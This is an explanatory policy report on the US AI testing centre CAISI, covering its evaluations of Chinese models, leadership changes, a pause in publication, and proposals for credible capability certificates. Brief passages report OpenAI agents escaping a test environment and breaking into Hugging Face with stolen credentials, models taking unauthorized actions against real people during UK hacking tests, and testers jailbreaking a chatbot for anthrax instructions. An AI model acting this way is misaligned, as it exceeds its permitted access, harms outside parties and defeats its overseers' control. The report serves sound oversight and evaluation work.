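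His summary was accurate for some tests and exaggerated for others. CAISI listed the scores again that December in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the best American score was 90.2% and DeepSeek's was 89.0%.

The security findings are open to several objections. "Twelve times as likely" is a relative figure, like the one that misled the FDA commissioner about plasma, so it could mean 48% against 4%, which would be alarming, or 1.2% against 0.1%. The political test covered only Chinese Communist Party narratives, so it could not show whether American models favour their own government. Outsiders cannot repeat tests that CAISI keeps private.

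CAISI has a good reason to keep some tests private. AI companies train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include a public benchmark's questions and answers. A model can then score well from memory. A private test avoids this, but readers have to trust whoever runs it.

### DeepSeek V4: eight months behind, but cheap

CAISI's next report on DeepSeek was more careful. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, put the new model about eight months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

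| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting software, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
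| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about two months earlier, on four of the nine benchmarks. It fell far behind on three, two of which used questions that DeepSeek could not easily have seen in advance. That fits the suspicion that public benchmarks overstate some models' abilities, though DeepSeek V4 may simply be worse at these kinds of tasks.

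To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school exams called item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI calculates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, if DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. DeepSeek V4 scored close to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

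The result depends on which benchmarks CAISI chose and how it weighted them. It weighted its five subjects equally, so the single set of abstract puzzles counted as much as all three mathematics tests together. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is the right safeguard. But the three tests on which DeepSeek did worst were missing from the December comparison, so a sceptic would want to see a dated public list of the benchmarks. CAISI also had an ordinary reason to add harder tests, since the best models were close to full marks on several of the old ones.

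CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 was good value. Companies charge by the token, a small piece of text, but some models use more tokens than others, so a low price per token doesn't guarantee a cheap answer. CAISI therefore compared what DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini, the most similar American model, cost on tasks that both had solved. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

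CAISI's headline findings in 2025 included DeepSeek's higher cost. CAISI's later finding in DeepSeek's favour was unwelcome to the Commerce Department, which wants the world to buy American AI. Because CAISI reported a result that went against its own department's interest, the eight-month gap is also easier to believe. Lutnick did not add a statement this time.

The published settings make much of the work repeatable. CAISI ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its own set-up by reproducing one of the company's scores. Earlier in the year it had invited comments on its draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which is meant to make such tests more transparent and reproducible. The DeepSeek V4 report did well by that standard, except on the private tests.

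### Two directors in three months

While CAISI's methods were improving, its leadership was unstable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but he lasted only four days. A department official told Mitchell only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defense secretary had declared the company a national security risk.

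The department did not publicly cite a conflict of interest as its reason for dropping Burns, although there is a reasonable argument against letting a recent Anthropic employee oversee tests of Anthropic's models. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, kept his job despite having worked at OpenAI.

His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the models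 are capable of.

Later that month the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the new agreements without explanation. Fall resigned in July after about three months. According to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, an official said the appointment was "always intended to be temporary". NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had started only at the end of June, also became acting head of CAISI. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the centre still had no permanent director in November.

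### The June order and the instruction to stop publishing

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked companies to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before a wider release. The order gives the main new tasks to agencies other than the testing centre. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency must develop "a classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities, according to a letter about the order by the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026). These agencies also decide how capable a model must be before the process covers it. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

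A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI would keep testing models for the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

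### Export controls on Anthropic's models

CAISI's tests also counted for little in a major decision that summer. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking, and at first let only about 40 organizations use it. The administration then imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to, formally made the decision.

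In Transformer's account, the real contest was between people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. The following Monday he held technical meetings with Anthropic and government officials. But Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI also had a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

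This account reconstructs private discussions, so some of it may be wrong. If it is broadly right, CAISI's problem was that nobody had to take its results into account, not that officials disbelieved them. The nuclear inspectors in Iraq had a similar experience when the CIA accepted that the Niger documents were not authentic and the invasion went ahead anyway.

### What actually stopped

In November 2026 an Associated Press article, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is not literally true, because CAISI has published at least three evaluations of Chinese models since the reported instruction. The table shows two of them alongside the earlier reports.

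| Published | Model | CAISI's main finding | Tested for Chinese censorship or propaganda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 and two others | Behind American models on performance, cost and security | Yes |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model so far, behind leading American ones | Yes |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | About eight months behind | No |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Level with an American model from December 2025 | No |
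| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (hacking only, with the UK) | Well below the best American models | No |

NIST's news list for the centre also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which its Chinese developer released on 14 August. More recent entries include advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

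The pause therefore lasted less than six weeks for Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report came out nine days after CAISI finished it, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

Two kinds of finding are missing, and the first is about censorship and propaganda. In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. Later reports have no such section. On 13 August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI was refusing to publish its findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content (Khanna (2026)). The June instruction cannot fully explain the omission, because the DeepSeek V4 report had already left the subject out a month earlier.

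The other gap is the lack of a full public evaluation of an American model. NIST's list shows none since the centre was renamed in June 2025, so this gap also predates the instruction. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the public has seen only a handful of reports. The instruction may have ended any chance of seeing the rest, but CAISI was already leaving most of its evaluations unpublished before it reportedly received the instruction.

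American models appear in the reports as a comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview, an American model, scored 57% with its developer's outer layer of safeguards switched off, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. These figures show an American lead in a report about a Chinese product, but the same 57% would be a warning in a report about Mythos.

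### How fair were the later reports?

CAISI was fairly generous to GLM-5.2 in its report on the model. It used a special prompt from the developer, Z.ai, that raised the model's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best model anyone could download when it came out, and that its hacking ability matched that of an American model only four months older. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on it.

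The safety comparison was less even. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it tested the American models with the filters their makers include in the public versions. It acknowledged that results, especially for safeguards, might differ on Z.ai's own service. The method makes sense for a model that anyone can download and run without filters, but it does not show how Z.ai's service compares with OpenAI's.

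The Kimi K3 tests came closest to an outside check, because CAISI ran them with the British institute, which the US government does not control. In one test, the model had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) points out that the simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so it was easier to break into than a real one.

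The joint report put GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench. Six days earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The difference is too large for chance alone to explain, and may come from how the testers ran or scored the benchmark. The error margins in such reports account for chance but not for these choices of method, which is one reason to want results from a second laboratory.

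### The framework nobody can read

The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026. It had not released the framework as of 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government that month. But Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

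Keeping the framework secret is harder to justify than keeping a test secret. A test loses its value if companies can train their models on the questions, but that risk does not apply to rules about which models to test and what happens if one does badly. Because the FDA published its vaccine criteria in advance, everyone could see that it had not adjusted them to fit the results. Nobody outside the government and the companies involved can check whether the AI framework has been adjusted in that way.

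On 29 September, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its stated role hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still calls it the industry's main point of contact with the government for testing.

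A more important change followed in October, when the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In April, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

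### The case for secrecy and closeness

The security argument is serious. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack, and companies might hesitate to hand over unreleased models with their safeguards removed if the results could become public. The NSA also knows far more about hacking than CAISI does. In his letter, Budd, a Republican like the president, backed the effort to secure critical infrastructure and called the NSA's expertise critical. But he asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because outside researchers and companies build on its work.

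The Kimi K3 report suggests a compromise, since it gives scores, methods and limits without explaining how to carry out an attack. Similar reports could be published on American models after their release.

Selective publication leaves readers less informed even if every published result is honest. Take the hypothetical evaluator from the start, which tests 1,000 systems, clears 780 and judges 220 unsafe. Suppose it publishes half of its clearances and none of its "unsafe" verdicts. That leaves 610 systems without a published result, of which 190 are unsafe. The chance that one of these systems is unsafe is therefore 31%, far below the 82% for a system with an "unsafe" verdict and not much above the 20% readers would have assumed without any tests.

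There is also a practical argument for having the centre close to the White House. A White House official told The Information that the staff were moved because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The export controls on Mythos support this argument, since CAISI was too far from the decision-makers to influence that decision. The Associated Press found that some people also think the president's attention could bring the centre a bigger budget.

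But the centre's influence is only useful if it can report unfavourable findings. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might soften or alter findings to please the AI industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the arrangement makes it easy to suspect. Cairncross reportedly helped order the pause in publication, his office withheld the framework documents, and he is now one of the two officials the centre's leaders are supposed to report to. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), published by the Brennan Center, a legal institute, before the move, already described the administration as too open to outside interests for people to trust its oversight of AI.

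The NSA's role revives an older worry about its influence over NIST, which had deferred to the agency over the Dual EC random number generator. The openness rules that NIST wrote afterwards cover encryption standards but not AI tests. Under the June order, the NSA's director can withhold an entire assessment from researchers.

### Britain's larger institute

Britain founded its own AI Safety Institute in 2023, and it now has far more money than its American counterpart, CAISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer puts the American budget at about $15 million and the British one at almost six times that. The two American figures are consistent, because Congress gave CAISI $10 million and a government technology fund lent it another $10 million to spend over two years, which adds $5 million a year. Together,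 the two comparisons suggest that the British budget is probably between $80 million and $90 million. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

Many of the British institute's staff came from OpenAI and Google. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them tricking a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' safety documents listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The difference may reflect what CAISI was allowed to disclose as much as what it found.

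The British institute also publishes more about American models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, calls it the most robust public evidence on AI progress from any government body in the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. She is not a neutral judge, but CAISI has published nothing comparable.

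Britain achieved this even though its institute has ties to politicians and the intelligence services. Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025, a former AI chief at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. The institute cannot regulate companies and, like CAISI, depends on their cooperation. The British government may find it easier to let the institute publish because most of the companies that might dislike the results are American.

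In August 2026, UK AISI published a finding against its own interest. During one of its hacking tests, OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The incident embarrassed the institute as well as the companies, because its own experiment had gone wrong. UK AISI said it was disclosing its findings and its response, and it changed its testing procedures.

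## Proposals for making AI capability certificates credible

An official certificate for an AI model would state whether the model has a particular dangerous capability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. In 2026, American lawmakers, researchers and AI companies proposed several ways to produce such findings. The proposals differ mainly in who picks the evaluator and who can stop the evaluator from publishing.

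### Why the tests are hard to open up

European regulators responded to suspicion by publishing pesticide studies, and NIST by inviting anyone to attack candidate ciphers. Neither remedy works well for AI. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon needs difficult questions about making one and their correct answers, so nobody should post the test online. A hacking test may rely on flaws that some computers still have. Even harmless questions lose their value once models have trained on them.

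Evaluators also need the company's permission to test an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards switched off. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on companies whose models could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune (2026). But the law behind the code does not explicitly require anyone to audit the companies' own tests.

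Few people are qualified to do this work, and AI companies want to hire them too. METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models, has to compete with those companies for staff, according to its founder, Elizabeth Barnes.

Results also go out of date within months. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 was four weeks old when the developer released GLM-5.3. A finding that a model lacks some ability can become wrong even if the model stays the same, because users may find better prompts or connect it to better tools.

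### A law for the federal centre

The most modest proposal would write the US testing centre's existing role into law. The House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress gave it for 2026.

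The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, along with another that would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Transformer reports that House rules kept the committee from going above $20 million. $20 million would be about a quarter of the British institute's budget.

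A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it attract staff. It would not require officials or companies to act on the centre's findings, and it would offer limited protection from the White House. The president dismissed the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics even though the bureau has a firm basis in law. A duty to publish results on fixed dates, like the one that covers the jobs figures, would do more than extra money to prevent another pause in publication.

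The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose task of promoting growth can conflict with safety. Britain took food safety advice away from its farming ministry for a similar reason. But the other departments have their own interests in AI. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the military wants to use those companies' models.

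### Licensed auditors and new regulators

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also drafted the broader Great American AI Act. Under their draft, the centre would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, and would license and oversee private organizations that audit AI companies. Leading developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. Airia, a software company, reports that audits would happen twice a year, that auditors could have no direct business relationship with the developer, and that the law would protect them from civil liability for their conclusions.

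Private auditors could probably pay more than a federal office, which would help with the shortage of qualified people. But if developers could choose among them, strict auditors would lose work to lenient ones. The protection from lawsuits would also remove one of the few penalties for careless work. Airia points out that the draft does not specify what evidence would prove that a company had complied. The draft would also override many state AI laws. That provision lost it most Democrats' support and, in Transformer's view, nearly all chance of passing in this Congress.

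Three proposals from late 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block the release of dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make companies publish and enforce safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations, according to Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). None of the three was law in early December.

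Such a regulator would give test results consequences, which they mostly lack now, but the results would also attract more pressure. A company that could lose a product launch over a test has a much stronger reason to lobby for an easier threshold than one that only gets advice. The president could also pressure a regulator inside the Commerce Department.

At a House hearing on 2 December, the Missouri Republican Eric Burlison asked what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so this is a fair worry. Congress could partly address it by setting the procedure in law and letting the regulator update the tests, as long as it announces each threshold before testing begins.

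Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, argued at the same hearing that the government should use its existing powers, including those of the Federal Trade Commission, and hold companies responsible for careless decisions. Penalties after an accident may make companies more careful, but they don't show in advance what a model can do. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Congress to require pre-release tests for dangerous hacking abilities and guarantee independent evaluators the access they need.

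### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

AI companies currently test their own models or choose the outside auditors who do. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits, and fund them with fees from companies. A company could then no longer reward an auditor for a favourable report by rehiring it.

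An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that auditors chosen and paid by the factories tended to record pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For a second group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment contributed. The results also may not carry over to AI certificates, because measuring pollution is much easier than finding out what an AI model can do.

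The clearinghouse's fees would be voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out. The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors to do the testing partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would itself be federal, and it would decide who may audit and assign auditors to companies. An administration that wanted lenient audits could pressure the clearinghouse instead of the auditors.

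A pooled fund under independent management would avoid some of that risk. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes one, with rules on which evaluators qualify and a list of approved methods that could change as the technology does. An outside organization, the Meridian Institute, initially managed the AI Safety Fund, an earlier pool of research money. A fund that pays evaluators still cannot force companies to give them access.

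### Evaluators inside OpenAI

METR shows how much independence a private evaluator can achieve without any new law. METR says it is funded mainly by donations and refuses money from employees of the leading AI companies. Barnes wrote that it had not accepted payment from those companies for running evaluations. However, the British AI Security Institute is one of its donors, so METR's agreement with the institute's findings is not fully independent support for them.

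METR still depends on the companies for access, and they attach conditions to it. In a review of how OpenAI had tested its downloadable gpt-oss models, METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI had read the text before publication and that METR had removed one passage at its request. The passage discussed how OpenAI had followed up on METR's advice to give clear criteria for its risk thresholds, and compared a published OpenAI paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI regards such drafts as confidential. METR did not change its conclusions.

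The relationship became more important in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge.

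Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is normal practice for security flaws, since early publication would help attackers. But readers of a certificate also need to know how the model performed before the problems were fixed.

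Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

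OpenAI did not explain what the three researchers had disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether they broke a reasonable rule. The damage to outside evaluation may be similar either way. Evaluators learn where to look from employees, who may say little to them after seeing colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about METR. The three feared that the company's statements about their firing had already discouraged employees from talking.

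On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company. Most of their work concerns alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intended, but the same terms would matter for tests of dangerous capabilities. The table draws on Transluce's announcement and Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

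| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks, no payment |
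| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of such terms. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on every request for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. In return, Transluce keeps editorial control and may reveal which requests OpenAI refused and whether the removals affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version.

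OpenAI also may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Critics told NPR that this was far less than Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

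An evaluator can have a financial conflict of interest even if no one pays it for the evaluation. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that hopes for such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Readers can at least see from the published terms where an evaluator's view may be incomplete. The ban on discussing internal models leaves the most serious gap in a certificate. OpenAI's own agents escaped during testing, so a model can do harm before the company sells it.

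### Tests by more than one government

A second government can check the first one's work without letting a company choose its own evaluator. Ten government bodies, including those of Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, belong to a network that the US centre founded in November 2024. In February 2026 the network published its first agreed practices for automated tests of AI models, along with questions it had not settled, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

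Joint testing catches more unsafe models only if the evaluators can make different mistakes. Suppose each of two evaluators wrongly clears 10% of unsafe models. If their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly clear only 1%. If they use the same questions and software, they will tend to miss the same models, and the figure will stay close to 10%.

The network's members are not neutral about AI. NIST says the US aims to use the network to promote practices that "reflect American values" and to advocate for US interests. China is not among the ten members, so its companies have little reason to accept the network's joint findings about their models. A permanent joint team would also have to decide who pays its staff, as the UN did when it stopped relying on inspectors lent by governments in Iraq. American companies can still refuse to give foreign governments their unreleased models.

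### How to seal the questions and publish the method

Whoever does the testing, secret questions make it possible to change the test after seeing the results. An evaluator can rule this out by publishing a hash, or short fingerprint, of the test in advance:

1. Before testing, the evaluator puts all the questions, the scoring rules and the pass threshold into one file and adds a long random number.
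2. It publishes the file's hash, with the date, along with a plain description of the method and the threshold.
3. It tests the model and publishes the score.
4. Later it shows the file to a second evaluator, or to everyone once the questions are no longer dangerous or useful. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

Changing a single character of the file would give a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same hash. Without the random number, someone who suspected what was in a short file could hash their guess and see whether the hashes matched.

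The evaluator can also publish a separate hash of each question and then reveal a few of the questions. If 5 of 100 questions are faulty, outsiders who see 20 chosen at random have about a 68% chance of seeing at least one faulty question. A public lottery held after the hashes are published should pick the 20, so that the evaluator cannot influence the choice. Questions too dangerous to publish could go to a few cleared experts instead.

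A hash proves only that a file has not changed. The test questions may still be bad, and a dishonest evaluator could commit to ten tests and reveal only the one with the most convenient result. To prevent this selective reporting, evaluators would have to register every test in one public place and report all of them, as pesticide companies must now do with their studies in Europe.

A second body should repeat the test. If it uses the same sealed questions, it can catch mistakes in running or scoring them. If it writes new questions to the same published description, it can also check whether the original ones were unusually easy or hard. Writing new questions costs more but is more convincing, because people who distrust the first evaluator's questions can still accept the result.

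In July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

A developer can learn an evaluator's test questions even when they are kept from the public. When the evaluator sends a question to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can record it and train its next model on the answer. The evaluator can ask for a copy of the model instead, but the developer may fear theft of its most valuable product.

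Secure computing could let a company and an evaluator test a model without showing each other their secrets. NIST announced that the US centre has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for this. In one common design, the company loads its model into a sealed part of a chip and the evaluator loads the questions. The chip runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed on beforehand. It also produces a signed record of which software it ran.

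This could make access less dependent on personal trust, but both sides have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. The company could also load a weaker model than the one it sells. Publishing a hash of the model would help if someone could later check that customers were getting the same version. Many tests of dangerous capabilities also need an expert to watch what the model does and try another approach, which is hard if the expert sees only a score.

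### When a model scores near the threshold

A published threshold may look precise, but it often leaves room for argument. Suppose an evaluator will call a model dangerous if it can solve at least 60% of a certain type of hacking task. The model solves 31 of 50 tasks, or 62%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 50) ≈ 0.13

so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anything from about 49% to 75%. If the evaluator uses 500 tasks and the model solves 310, the score is still 62%, but the range narrows to between 58% and 66%. Both ranges include 60%, so neither test settles the matter. At this success rate, the evaluator would need about 2,300 tasks before the whole range lay above the threshold.

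The evaluator therefore needs a rule for doubtful cases. A cautious rule treats a model as dangerous unless the whole range lies below 60%, while a lenient rule treats it as safe unless the whole range lies above 60%.

| Result | Tasks solved out of 50 | Tasks solved out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe under both rules | 0–23 | 0–278 |
| Dangerous under the cautious rule only | 24–36 | 279–321 |
| Dangerous under both rules | 37–50 | 322–500 |

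Our model falls in the middle row both times, so its verdict depends on the rule. If officials choose the rule after seeing the score, they are choosing the verdict. Argentina's economy minister put himself in this position when he postponed a new inflation index until inflation had come down.

The rule also affects whether a company wants a larger test. Under the lenient rule, a company benefits from a small test, because a model can solve 36 of 50 tasks (72%) and still pass. The cautious rule gives a company with a safe model a reason to want a large test that can clear it. This rule will hold back some models that are really below the threshold, but the company can make that less likely by paying for more tasks.

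The testing standard must also fix the number of attempts. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. An evaluator that counts single attempts and one that counts the best of ten could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Attackers can usually try many times, which is a reason to allow several attempts in a hacking test.

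These ranges assume that the tasks are a random sample of all the tasks that matter. NIST guidance described by ExecutiveGov distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A test may measure the first almost exactly and still leave the second uncertain. If 20 of the 50 tasks involve the same kind of software flaw, the test provides less information than 50 unrelated tasks would, and the true range is wider than the formula gives.

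### Measuring how much a model helps people

Besides testing models with biology exams, evaluators try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. A model with a high exam score might still not help someone make a weapon, because that person might already know the answers or might fail in the laboratory anyway.

On 24 November 2026 the US centre published draft guidance on the subject (SP 2400-801), announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026; "SI" stands for super intelligence). The draft is open for public comment, so outside researchers can object to the method before the centre settles on it.

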